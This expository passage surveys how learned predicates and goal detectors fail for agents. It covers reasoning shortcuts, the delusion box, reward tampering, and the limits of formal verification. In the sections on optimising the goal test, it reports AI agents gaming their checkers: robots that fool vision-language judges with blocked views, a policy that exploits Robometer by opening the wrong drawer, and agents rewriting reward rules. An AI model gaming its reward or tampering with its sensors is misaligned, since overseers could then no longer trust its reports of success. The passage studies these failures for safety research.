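The kitchen robot could have the same problem. Suppose an engineer trains classifiers for in(cup, sink) and clean(table) on recordings marked only "job done" or "not done", where the job is done if both conditions are true. The network can swap the two predicates and still label every recording correctly, so high task accuracy alone is not evidence that a predicate means what its name suggests. If the owner later asks only for in(cup, sink), the robot may wipe the table and stop. The goal is still readable, but, as McDermott warned about names in programs, the name shows only what the programmer had in mind.

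Something similar can happen to agents that learn by trial and error. Marconato and colleagues describe work by Elena Umili and others on an agent that must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door, while avoiding lava. The pickaxe and the gem play the same role in the task, so the agent can swap their symbols and still learn the task equally well. The swap matters only when someone reuses the symbols in another task. Umili and colleagues found extremely high numbers of such shortcuts in commonly used task formulas.

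### Counting the meanings that fit

Let *g* be the true values of all the concepts in a scene, α(g) the values that the network gives them, and β the rules, which turn concept values into an answer. If α always returns the true values, it is the intended mapping. Any other mapping α that the network can learn is a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

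The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable mappings that pass this test, minus one for the intended mapping. This count includes only mappings that always give the same output for the same concept values, though a network can also mix several of them.

The everyday driving rule covers four possible scenes. Only the empty scene gives "go", so the network has to read it correctly. The other three all give "stop", so the network can read each of them as any of the three. This makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. Fifteen of the shortcuts would make the ambulance drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian.

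When M combinations of concepts give the same answer, they multiply the number of mappings by Mᴹ, if all of them occur in the data and the network can learn any mapping. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations give "stop", and the factor rises from 27 to 7⁷ = 823,543.

Shortcuts are impossible if every combination of symbols leads to a different answer and the training data cover them all. When combinations share answers, the choice of training examples can still rule shortcuts out. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and learns only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Training it on 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 as well leaves only the intended reading.

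Marconato and colleagues present a proof that, for systems that reason with probabilities, if the count of unintended mappings is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the intended concepts, under their assumptions about the data and the rules. So once someone has shown that no other mapping fits, task accuracy is evidence that the network's symbols have their intended meanings.

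### A small addition puzzle

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this check as a puzzle that a solver can work through before anyone trains a network. In their example, four network outputs n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃ should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are two rules:

n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3

If each digit is used exactly once, eight assignments satisfy both rules. Only (0, 1, 2, 3) is intended, so the other seven are shortcuts. One of them, (0, 2, 1, 3), exchanges 1 and 2. Telling the system that n₁ is 1 forces n₂ to be 2 but leaves two assignments, because n₀ and n₃ can still be exchanged. Telling it that n₀ is 0 as well leaves only the intended assignment.

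Takemura and colleagues show that trying to exchange each pair of concepts can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rules are that each output is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two digits breaks a rule, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the rules as well as (0, 1, 2) does.

Deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The solver still took only about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, although it stopped counting shortcuts at 10,000. It reached that limit on a driving benchmark with 21 outputs. Removing the shortcuts there took 21 added constraints, each fixing the meaning of one output, which amounted to specifying the concepts by hand. The full training data might require fewer constraints, since this test used only a handful of made-up driving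 examples.

### What the remedies cost

Applying the same count to the everyday driving rule gives a rough comparison of the remedies, assuming that all four scenes occur in the data and that each remedy works perfectly.

| Remedy | Shortcuts left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | None |
| Label *pedestrian* in every image | 3 | A person's time |
| Train on the emergency rule as well | 3 | Recordings of emergency driving |
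| Reconstruct the scene from the concepts | 5 | A second network, hard to train on street scenes |
| Name each object separately | 3 | A reliable object detector |
| Flag uncertain concepts | 26 | Several networks, or a more complex one |

Labelling pedestrians leaves the same three shortcuts as adding the emergency rule. In all three, the network detects pedestrians correctly but may misread the traffic light when a pedestrian is in view. That mistake does no harm under either rule, but it could under a third rule.

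A second task helps only if it distinguishes concepts that the first task lets the network confuse. A network trained on both the sums and the products of the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the numbers. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the products and write, incorrectly, that this removes every shortcut. Also asking which digit is larger removes these swaps.

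In **reconstruction**, a second network has to rebuild the image from the concepts. It can't do this if the first network has merged pedestrians with red lights, because the merged concept doesn't specify which to draw. Swapping the two concepts loses no information, so reconstruction doesn't prevent it. Rebuilding a street scene is also difficult, since the network must separate the pedestrian from the background.

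**Separate processing** means that the software cuts out each object and the network gives each one a single name. A pedestrian in view then can't change how the network reads a traffic light, but the swap and the two possible mergers remain. Separate processing works much better for sums of two digits, where it leaves no shortcut if the training data include every pair. For driving, the software has to find the objects first, and its mistakes add noise to the training.

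**Uncertainty estimates.** The *bears* method trains several networks that all give correct answers but are rewarded for interpreting the concepts differently. If one network classifies a pedestrian as *pedestrian* and another as *red_light*, their averaged predictions for both concepts are uncertain. The networks agree on *green_light*, so the averaged prediction for that concept stays confident. A person can then label only the uncertain concepts. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

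An ordinary network gives no such warning, partly because many systems store a separate probability for each concept. Suppose a scene contains a pedestrian and the network can't determine which of the two names applies. If it gives each concept a probability of 0.5, the system treats the two as independent when it applies the rules and computes a 25% chance that neither is present, so the car might go. Training penalises this, which pushes the network towards assigning high probability to one concept, whether or not it is the correct one.

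Renaming the concepts after training takes less effort than any of these, but it works only when the concepts have simply swapped names. If *red_light* covers both pedestrians and red lights, renaming it cannot separate them.

### What happened when researchers added rules

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested several systems on handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The systems learned from the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which allow two unintended readings of the digits 2, 3 and 4. Takemura and Inoue then added more sums and measured how many digits each system read correctly.

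| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 added | With 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41% | 97% | 99% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41% | 68% | 99.5% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A network that read every 0 and 1 correctly and every other digit wrongly would score about 41%, as one would expect from a shortcut. Once 0 + 2 = 2 is added, only the intended reading fits, so ambiguous rules can't explain the errors in the last two columns. Training may fail to find the right meaning even when no other fits. Logic Tensor Networks scored about the same as a network that always answered with the same digit.

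In another test, Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. NeurASP classified 99% of the rotated sixes as something other than 9 and recognised none of the upright sixes. Its overall accuracy was still 88%, because most of the test digits were not sixes. Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92% of the sixes, and another system, DeepStochLog, recognised 98%. When the researchers removed the labels for 9 instead, the figures were 66% and 96%.

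### Whether labels or pretraining can fix the meaning

Defenders of learned predicates can reply that this problem comes from withholding labels, and that a few labels would solve it. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. The network was given one labelled image per concept. It turns every image into a list of numbers, and the closer those numbers are to a labelled example's, the more probable that concept becomes. On one addition task, the network read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that used no labelled examples. On small Sudoku boards, it read 99% correctly, compared with 32%.

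Handwritten digits suit this method because images of the same digit look alike. A typical image of "reachable" would be harder to choose. Marconato and colleagues found that full concept labels and a few labelled examples each prevented all shortcuts on benchmarks with digits and simple shapes, but neither did so on real driving images. One possible reason is that a flexible network can fit the labels for the combinations of concepts it has seen and still misread others. In the worst case, ruling this out requires labels for every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-no concept.

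Broad pretraining might provide much of this information without extra labelling. To match millions of images with their captions, a model has to distinguish colours, shapes and common objects, so Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks. A model trained this way seems unlikely to swap pedestrians and red lights, because people rarely confuse the two in captions.

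Pretrained models can still miss basic visual concepts, which is evidence against relying on pretraining. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) describes a puzzle in which a Qwen3-VL model proposed a complicated rule when the answer depended only on whether shapes were round. Marconato and colleagues cite work on language models that write programs with poorly grounded symbols and still solve their tasks accurately. Whether pretrained models learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is an open question.

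Captions also help less with distinctions that people rarely write down, such as whether a cup is in a steel sink or on the steel beside it. If an engineer later trains the model only on whether whole jobs succeed, that training may not be enough to preserve the symbols' original meanings. To check whether the network has swapped the meanings of *pedestrian* and *red light*, the engineer can show it a pedestrian with no red light in view and look at the value of *pedestrian*, since the network would decide to stop either way.

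## What happens when an agent optimises the goal test

Engineers measure a classifier's error rate on a sample of cases, such as photographs of cups in and beside sinks. An agent that searches for a way to pass its goal test keeps only the outcomes the test accepts, including any it accepts wrongly, rather than drawing from that sample.

### A 2% error rate among 1,000 outcomes

Suppose the kitchen robot can bring about 1,000 outcomes, and the cup is in the sink in 10 of them. Its classifier for in(cup, sink) accepts 95% of these 10 and 2% of the other 990.

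| Outcome | Number | Accepted on average |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in the sink | 10 | 9.5 |
| Cup somewhere else | 990 | 19.8 |

About two thirds of the outcomes the classifier accepts (19.8 of 29.3) are false successes. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false cases, only 2% of the cases it accepted would be false. The share is higher here because few of the things a robot can do with a cup put it in the sink. To bring the share down to 5%, the classifier could accept only about one in every 2,000 wrong outcomes.

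This calculation assumes that the robot picks an accepted outcome at random. A planner normally picks the one that takes the least effort, which may be leaving the cup on the draining board rather than lowering it into the basin.

Learning by trial and error can make the problem worse. If the classifier always gives the same answer for the same scene, it wrongly accepts the same 20 or so outcomes every time. An agent that finds one of them can learn to produce it on every attempt. If it does, all the successes it declares are false, even though the classifier still accepts only 2% of the wrong outcomes.

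*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect checkers in the training of language models, concludes that an agent can exploit a checker's error only if it can reach the situation that triggers the error. In one experiment it covers, models were trained to solve maths problems using a yes-no judge that sometimes accepted empty answers. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

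### Reward machines and uncertain labels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward machine is an automaton that gives this reward when predicates become true in the right order. Suppose the robot must put the cup in the sink and then wipe the table. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when in(cup, sink) becomes true. When clean(table) becomes true in u₁, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops.

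The machine depends on a labelling function:

L : S × A × S → 2^P

L takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and returns the predicates in P that hold. Most research on reward machines assumed that L's output was always correct.

In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked what an agent should do without a perfect labelling function. In their main example, a mining robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it may go to the depot with nothing of value.

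A follow-up, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, gave the robot a probability of gold for each cell. Two cells contain only pyrite, but the robot gives one a 60% chance of gold and the other 30%. The study compared three ways of tracking the machine's state:

- **Thresholding** treats a predicate as true if its probability is at least 50%.
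- **Independent updating** keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- **Direct estimation** uses a model that estimates the machine's state from the whole history, so it can allow for readings that share an error.

The agents behaved as follows in three simulated environments:

| Tracking method | Gold mining | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
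| Thresholding | Digs at the 60% cell and leaves with pyrite | Reverses through red lights | Does the chores |
| Independent updating | Digs in the same cells repeatedly | Waits for green | Wanders about outside the kitchen |
| Direct estimation | Digs in several cells | Waits for green | Does the chores |

The car in the traffic-light task has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't observe the light while reversing. Because the light is red less than half the time, thresholding records that the car has not run a red light.

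Independent updating fails because it counts the same evidence many times. One dig in the 30% cell gives a 0.3 probability of having gold, and *k* digs give 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which exceeds 0.95 after nine digs, although the cell either has gold or doesn't. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't check from outside. After ten steps in the hallway, independent updating gives a 98% probability that any particular chore has been done.

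Li and colleagues trained their agents on the true reward, so the agents gained nothing by inflating their estimates. The agents acted badly because they had the wrong information about their own progress.

Direct estimation performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels in every environment, including a fourth with a simulated robot car. But outside the gold-mining example, its model learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the correct machine states. The grounding therefore came from the simulator, and a new reward machine would need new labels.

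### Learning the machine from noisy sensors

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) did not rely on perfect labels and had the agent learn the reward machine as well. One of their examples shows the same effect as the 1,000 outcomes. Two of the 108 cells in an office contain coffee machines. If a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both in cells with a machine and in cells without one, the probability that a detection is correct is only 0.65, because the other 106 cells produce so many false alarms.

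They describe noise by this second figure, the probability that a detection is correct, and test values of 100%, 90% and 80%. The sensors are more accurate than the lower values suggest, because by the same arithmetic, 80% of coffee detections are correct only if the sensor is right in about 99.5% of cells.

When the sensor for the first required event was noisy, the agent learned to fetch coffee, and to fetch both coffee and mail, at all three levels (100%, 90% and 80%). It also learned to visit four places in order at 100% and 90%, but did worse at 80% because of one difficult set of maps. When Parac and colleagues varied the number of places at 80%, performance was high with up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Longer sequences are more likely to contain a misreading, so the agent has fewer clean examples to learn from. An earlier method that assumes perfect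 labels solved these office tasks when there was no noise but did much worse when there was.

When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than a correct one written by hand. The handwritten machine goes straight to success if the sensors report coffee and the office at the same moment. Noise therefore moves a little probability into the success state by mistake at each step, and the episode can end early once enough has built up. The learned machine accumulates this probability more slowly. A correct specification can thus be a poor choice for a robot with imperfect sensors.

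The method uses independent updating, and the agent's reward depends on the resulting belief. If the agent stands beside a coffee machine and the sensor keeps firing, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but found that it made little practical difference. One reason may be their assumption that the agent learns with certainty when it has completed the task, perhaps from a human supervisor. The experiments therefore concern noise in the predicates for intermediate steps, so a robot that had to judge its own final success could do worse.

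### Agents that satisfied the detector

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips. When OpenAI announced the work, it described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people comparing the clips.

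Models now often judge whether a goal has been achieved. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) had robots learn 40 tasks from scratch, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 as the judge, the robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks. On many of the others, GPT-5's estimates of progress were high while true success stayed near zero. The robots had learned to position the camera or the objects so that GPT-5 scored a blocked view as lifting, or a nearby gripper as a grasp.

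The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. Hallucinated success was the main error in 42% of the failures with GPT-5 and 38% of those with Gemini 3 Pro, but only 9% with SOLE-R1, a model they had trained for this purpose. SOLE-R1 reached 50% success on 24 tasks. Its training included clumsy and failed attempts, and a version trained without the failed ones was easier to exploit. But SOLE-R1 more often failed to detect real progress, such as a brief contact, which was the main error in 34% of its failures, compared with 14% for GPT-5.

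*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more extreme case. An agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language model but never completed the task.

Measuring true success reveals failures like these. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that is easier to miss, because true success rises as well. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one. The researchers trained it further with different rewards, including scores from Robometer and RoboReward-8B, two models that judge robot videos.

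| Reward during further training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% |
| True completion, from the simulator | 31% | 16% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23% | 26% |

When Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real robot arm, those trained with Robometer succeeded in 18% of trials and those trained on true completion in 20%. However, 24% of trials with the Robometer-trained policies ended with the wrong drawer open, compared with 10% for the others. A developer who tracked only the success rate would miss this difference.

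Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of these failures achieved very little, so they were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

### Predicting which errors will grow

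Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises large departures from the initial policy. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of an attempt τ and r(τ) is its score, the best new policy is:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Both outcomes should therefore become more common, while attempts that achieve little should become rarer.

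A rough calculation comes close to the measured rates. If every attempt had the average score for its type and 1/β were 2, the success rate would rise from 17% to 30% and the wrong-drawer rate from 14% to 23%. Under strong optimisation, the result depends more on which attempts score highest. In two training runs with a more restricted policy, wrong-drawer attempts scored highest, and true success fell.

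Developers can use the formula to test for this problem before training. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of each kind of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues tried this in nine studies, and it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The test predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer raised them from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

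The test works only if someone has thought of the failure. If the labellers had put the wrong-drawer attempts under "other failures", the average for that group would have hidden them.

Luo and colleagues also offer a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, creates new images and has Robometer score those, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. This raised success to 31% and left wrong drawers at 16%, the same as training on true completion. But the designers have to specify which drawer the instruction refers to, which is what Robometer gets wrong.

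### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an agent that can use a "delusion box", a device that replaces the agent's observations with any the agent chooses. For the kitchen robot, this might be a photograph of a cup in a sink, hung in front of its camera.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), since the agent might earn the full reward in a world without a box. The box is therefore the better choice once

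P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.8, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 0.83. For any r below 1, exploration can bring P close enough to 1 that the agent will use the box. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents with a goal, if the goal test is a function of observations. An agent that seeks only knowledge would not consistently use the box.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed experiments in which a delusion box is a natural part of the environment, such as a physics simulation where an agent can distort the light around it. The robots in SOLE-R1 did something similar when they exploited blocked views, although they learned the behaviour from rewards and need not have planned to deceive themselves.

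A designer could forbid the robot to touch its camera, much as the hands-off annotation forbids changes to a condition. To rule out the photograph, the rule would also have to cover the space in front of the lens, but the robot's arm often has to pass through that space.

### Goals about a model of the world

Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then apply the goal to the model. The utility of a history h is:

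u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here q is the learned model, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including facts that the agent can't observe directly. Suppose the robot assigns a 10% probability to the cup being in the sink and then hangs up the photograph. The history includes this action, so the model predicts that the camera will show a cup in the sink whether or not the cup is there. The new image is therefore no evidence of where the cup is, and the probability stays at 10%.

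The belief-space goal PrIn(cup, sink, 0.95) has the same structure, but it gives this protection only if the sensor model includes the possibility of a photograph. Otherwise, a photograph of the cup in the sink would raise the probability as if the cup had been moved there.

The proposal also assumes that the designer can find the cup and the sink in a model the agent has learned for itself. Hibbard suggests describing them with text, images or other data, and having the software search the model for matching structures. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. An incorrect match would be harder to notice. If the description of "in the sink" matched a structure for "on steel", the agent would ignore the photograph and put the cup on the steel worktop. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

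### Tampering with the test and with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes changes to the reward function from changes to its inputs. An agent that earns reward for diamonds could rewrite the reward function so that rocks count too, or leave it unchanged and present fake diamonds.

The first kind appears in a small grid world. The reward rule mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and a user will correct it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rule by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward-seeking agent changes the rule so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and collects both.

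One remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current rule, so that it gains nothing by changing the rule. In one version, the agent takes into account how a correction would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. In the other, it ignores this effect, so it doesn't avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

Another remedy is for the agent to treat the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. The designer must then specify how feedback relates to those wishes, and an agent that assumes the feedback is sincere will misinterpret feedback that it has corrupted.

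Keeping the rule intact doesn't protect its inputs. The first remedy applies the rule to the state of the world, so the agent must already have a reliable way to identify diamonds. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents corrupted inputs with a function d_s. The agent receives d_s(ř) instead of the original reward ř, and if it has altered its sensor to always report 1, d_s(ř) is 1 whatever ř is. Similarly, the kitchen robot with a photograph in front of its camera has the same goal and classifier as before, but the image no longer depends on the sink.

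### Getting an answer out of the model

A system that predicts camera images might already contain the information its owner needs. It may have to represent both the photograph and the real position of the cup to predict what the camera will show after the robot hangs up the photograph. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

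One approach is to train a second network to answer questions such as "Is the cup in the sink?" from the predictor's internal state, using cases in which people know the answer. But a network that reports the cup's position as the predictor represents it and a network that works out what a person would conclude from the video could both get all these cases right. The training answers therefore don't distinguish between the two networks, just as they didn't rule out the swapped meanings of *pedestrian* and *red_light*.

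The two networks disagree only when the video would fool a person. Engineers can create some of these cases by hanging up photographs and recording where the cup really is. They can't do this for a trick nobody has thought of, and if an agent finds one during training, people will label the result as a success.

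## What formal verification of a goal-directed agent covers

Formal verification aims to show that a program has a stated property in every situation that a mathematical model allows, whereas tests only cover situations that somebody has thought of. For agents with explicit goals, the main technique is model checking. An engineer writes the property as a formula, and a program called a model checker searches every possible run of the agent for a violation. If the checker finds one, it returns that run so the engineer can see what went wrong. Otherwise, the property holds for everything the model includes.

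An agent's runs depend on what its sensors report, so the engineer also has to decide which reports are possible and whether they can be false.

### Choices checked against beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, checked agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen. Their checker runs the actual agent program, returns to each point where the run could have gone differently, and tries the alternatives. The researchers first work out from the code which beliefs can reach the agent from outside, and the checker then supplies these in every combination, including some that make no physical sense.

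The usual safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They verify the agent's choices "given the beliefs it has", so they prove that it never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

One of their case studies is a cruise control program whose goal is to drive at the speed limit. Four beliefs can arrive from outside: the gap to the car in front is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. This gives 16 combinations, some of which have the driver pressing both pedals. They proved:

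□(A accelerate → B safe)

In every run, whenever the program accelerates the car, it believes that the gap is safe. Other researchers had already proved that cars don't collide if they keep the safe gap given by a formula based on their positions, speeds, braking power and reaction time. Dennis and colleagues assume that the software evaluates this formula correctly. They tested the complete program only in a simple simulation, which calculated "safe" from the simulated cars' own positions and speeds. Neither the proof nor the test involved a radar that could misjudge the gap.

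Model checking can find real faults. In a satellite controller, it revealed cases that the team had missed when testing in simulation and on hardware, where they pushed the satellites off course by hand. In one such case, a report of a newly broken thruster arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. But the search grows quickly. Checking one property took ten seconds and 33 states when no thruster could fail, while checking another with three thrusters that could fail took 79 minutes and 16,609 states.

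Dennis and colleagues don't extend their proofs beyond the agent's beliefs because they think nobody can exhaustively verify a system together with its real environment. A detailed model of the environment also contains assumptions that people relying on the proof may never see, so the researchers prefer to state these separately. In a search-and-rescue example, they proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square of a small grid. To conclude that it will actually find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the robot detects a person exactly when they share a square, it is always right about which square it is in, and the person doesn't move. The first two serve the same purpose as the axiom that made Rao and Georgeff's agents "competent".

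The objection is that many accidents begin with a false belief. If a car's radar misses a motorcycle, the program believes the gap is safe and accelerates, which the theorem permits. Similarly, a proof that the kitchen robot stops only when it believes in(cup, sink) would still hold whenever the robot stopped because it wrongly believed the cup was in the sink.

Dennis and colleagues hope to extend their method to theorems that begin with an assumption such as "sensor data are correct 98% of the time". Even their example of such a theorem ends with a claim about what the agent believes. A small error rate for single readings can also add up to a large chance of error over a whole journey. Suppose a car's detector has a recall of 0.98, meaning that it detects 98% of the pedestrians present, and the car meets one pedestrian at each of 20 crossings. If the errors are independent, the chance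 that it detects all 20 is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. To raise that chance to 0.98, the recall would have to be about 0.999.

### Turning a classifier's errors into probabilities

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of object. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use this table to calculate the probability that a whole system meets a requirement. In their example, a car must stop just before a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise.

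1. The analyst fixes the truth, for example that a pedestrian is waiting.
2. For each position and speed of the car, the software takes the probability of each possible label from the confusion matrix.
3. It works out what the controller would do in response to each label, and so where the car would be next and how fast it would be going.
4. The results form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.
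5. A model checker calculates the probability that the chain satisfies the requirement.

In one case, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The car starts so fast that it has to slow down at each of ten steps. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop. It therefore needs either label for nine steps and the correct one at the tenth:

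(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

(The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place.) Mistaking the pedestrian for an object causes harm only at the last step, when it makes the car drive on. An overall accuracy score would not show this. Higher recall made the simulated car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but the accompanying loss of precision made it more likely to stop when nobody was there.

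The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors at different steps are independent. If the classifier gave the same label throughout the approach, the car would stop two thirds of the time instead of 9%, even with the same confusion matrix. Assuming independence may therefore understate how often the car stops, though it could overstate the success rate of a system that needs only one correct reading out of many.

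Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it. On 11,108 images, the network classified the heading as follows:

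| True heading | Classified as left | Classified as straight | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The model uses these percentages, including the 0%, as its transition probabilities, so it assumes the network never mistakes left for right. But finding no such error in 2,101 images shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but these left out errors that never occurred in the data, and the software could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

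They also added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with large errors. It rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated probability of breaking either rule fell. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The model treats rejections as independent, so it gives ten in a row a probability of about one in 30 million. The real probability could be much higher, because a condition such as low sun could easily cause all ten.

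Păsăreanu and colleagues state their main assumptions, which are that the images are representative and that conditions don't change after the analysis. The probability their method gives therefore applies to the airport and weather in the images.

### Proving safety up to an error bound

An engineer can prove that a system is safe as long as its perception error stays below a limit, and then test whether the error stays below it, instead of assigning probabilities to errors. Suppose the kitchen robot's estimate of the cup's position is never more than three centimetres off. If the robot stops only when the estimate puts the whole cup more than three centimetres inside the basin, it can't stop with the cup outside.

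The proof is harder for a moving system because small errors can add up over time. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks whether a system stays safe for a set time under the worst possible sequence of perception errors and outside disturbances. The check doesn't assume that the errors are independent, because it also covers sequences in which every error points the same way.

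The error limit still has to be justified. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) describes a system that learns to estimate its state from images and to bound the error of those estimates. The bound holds only near the training data, so the controller keeps the system close to states it visited in training. *VISION-SLS* (2026) also uses an error bound calibrated from data. In a driving test with laser range readings, it kept the vehicle safe in 100% of cases, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee applies "given a valid overbound", meaning that the real errors never exceed the limit.

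Checking such a limit takes a lot of data. If 3,000 independent trials produce no error above the limit, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 readings will have a larger error. For the 20 crossings, showing that recall is at least 0.999 would likewise take about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, under conditions like those on the road.

Like a probability for the cup's position, a limit in centimetres leaves out mistakes about what an object is.

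### The dispute over "guaranteed safe" AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using verification to control much more capable AI systems. The design combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must remain true, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the range of possible outcomes where it can't be exact.

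Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, much as Smith had argued in 1985. Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough to predict, say, how a new virus will affect a human body.

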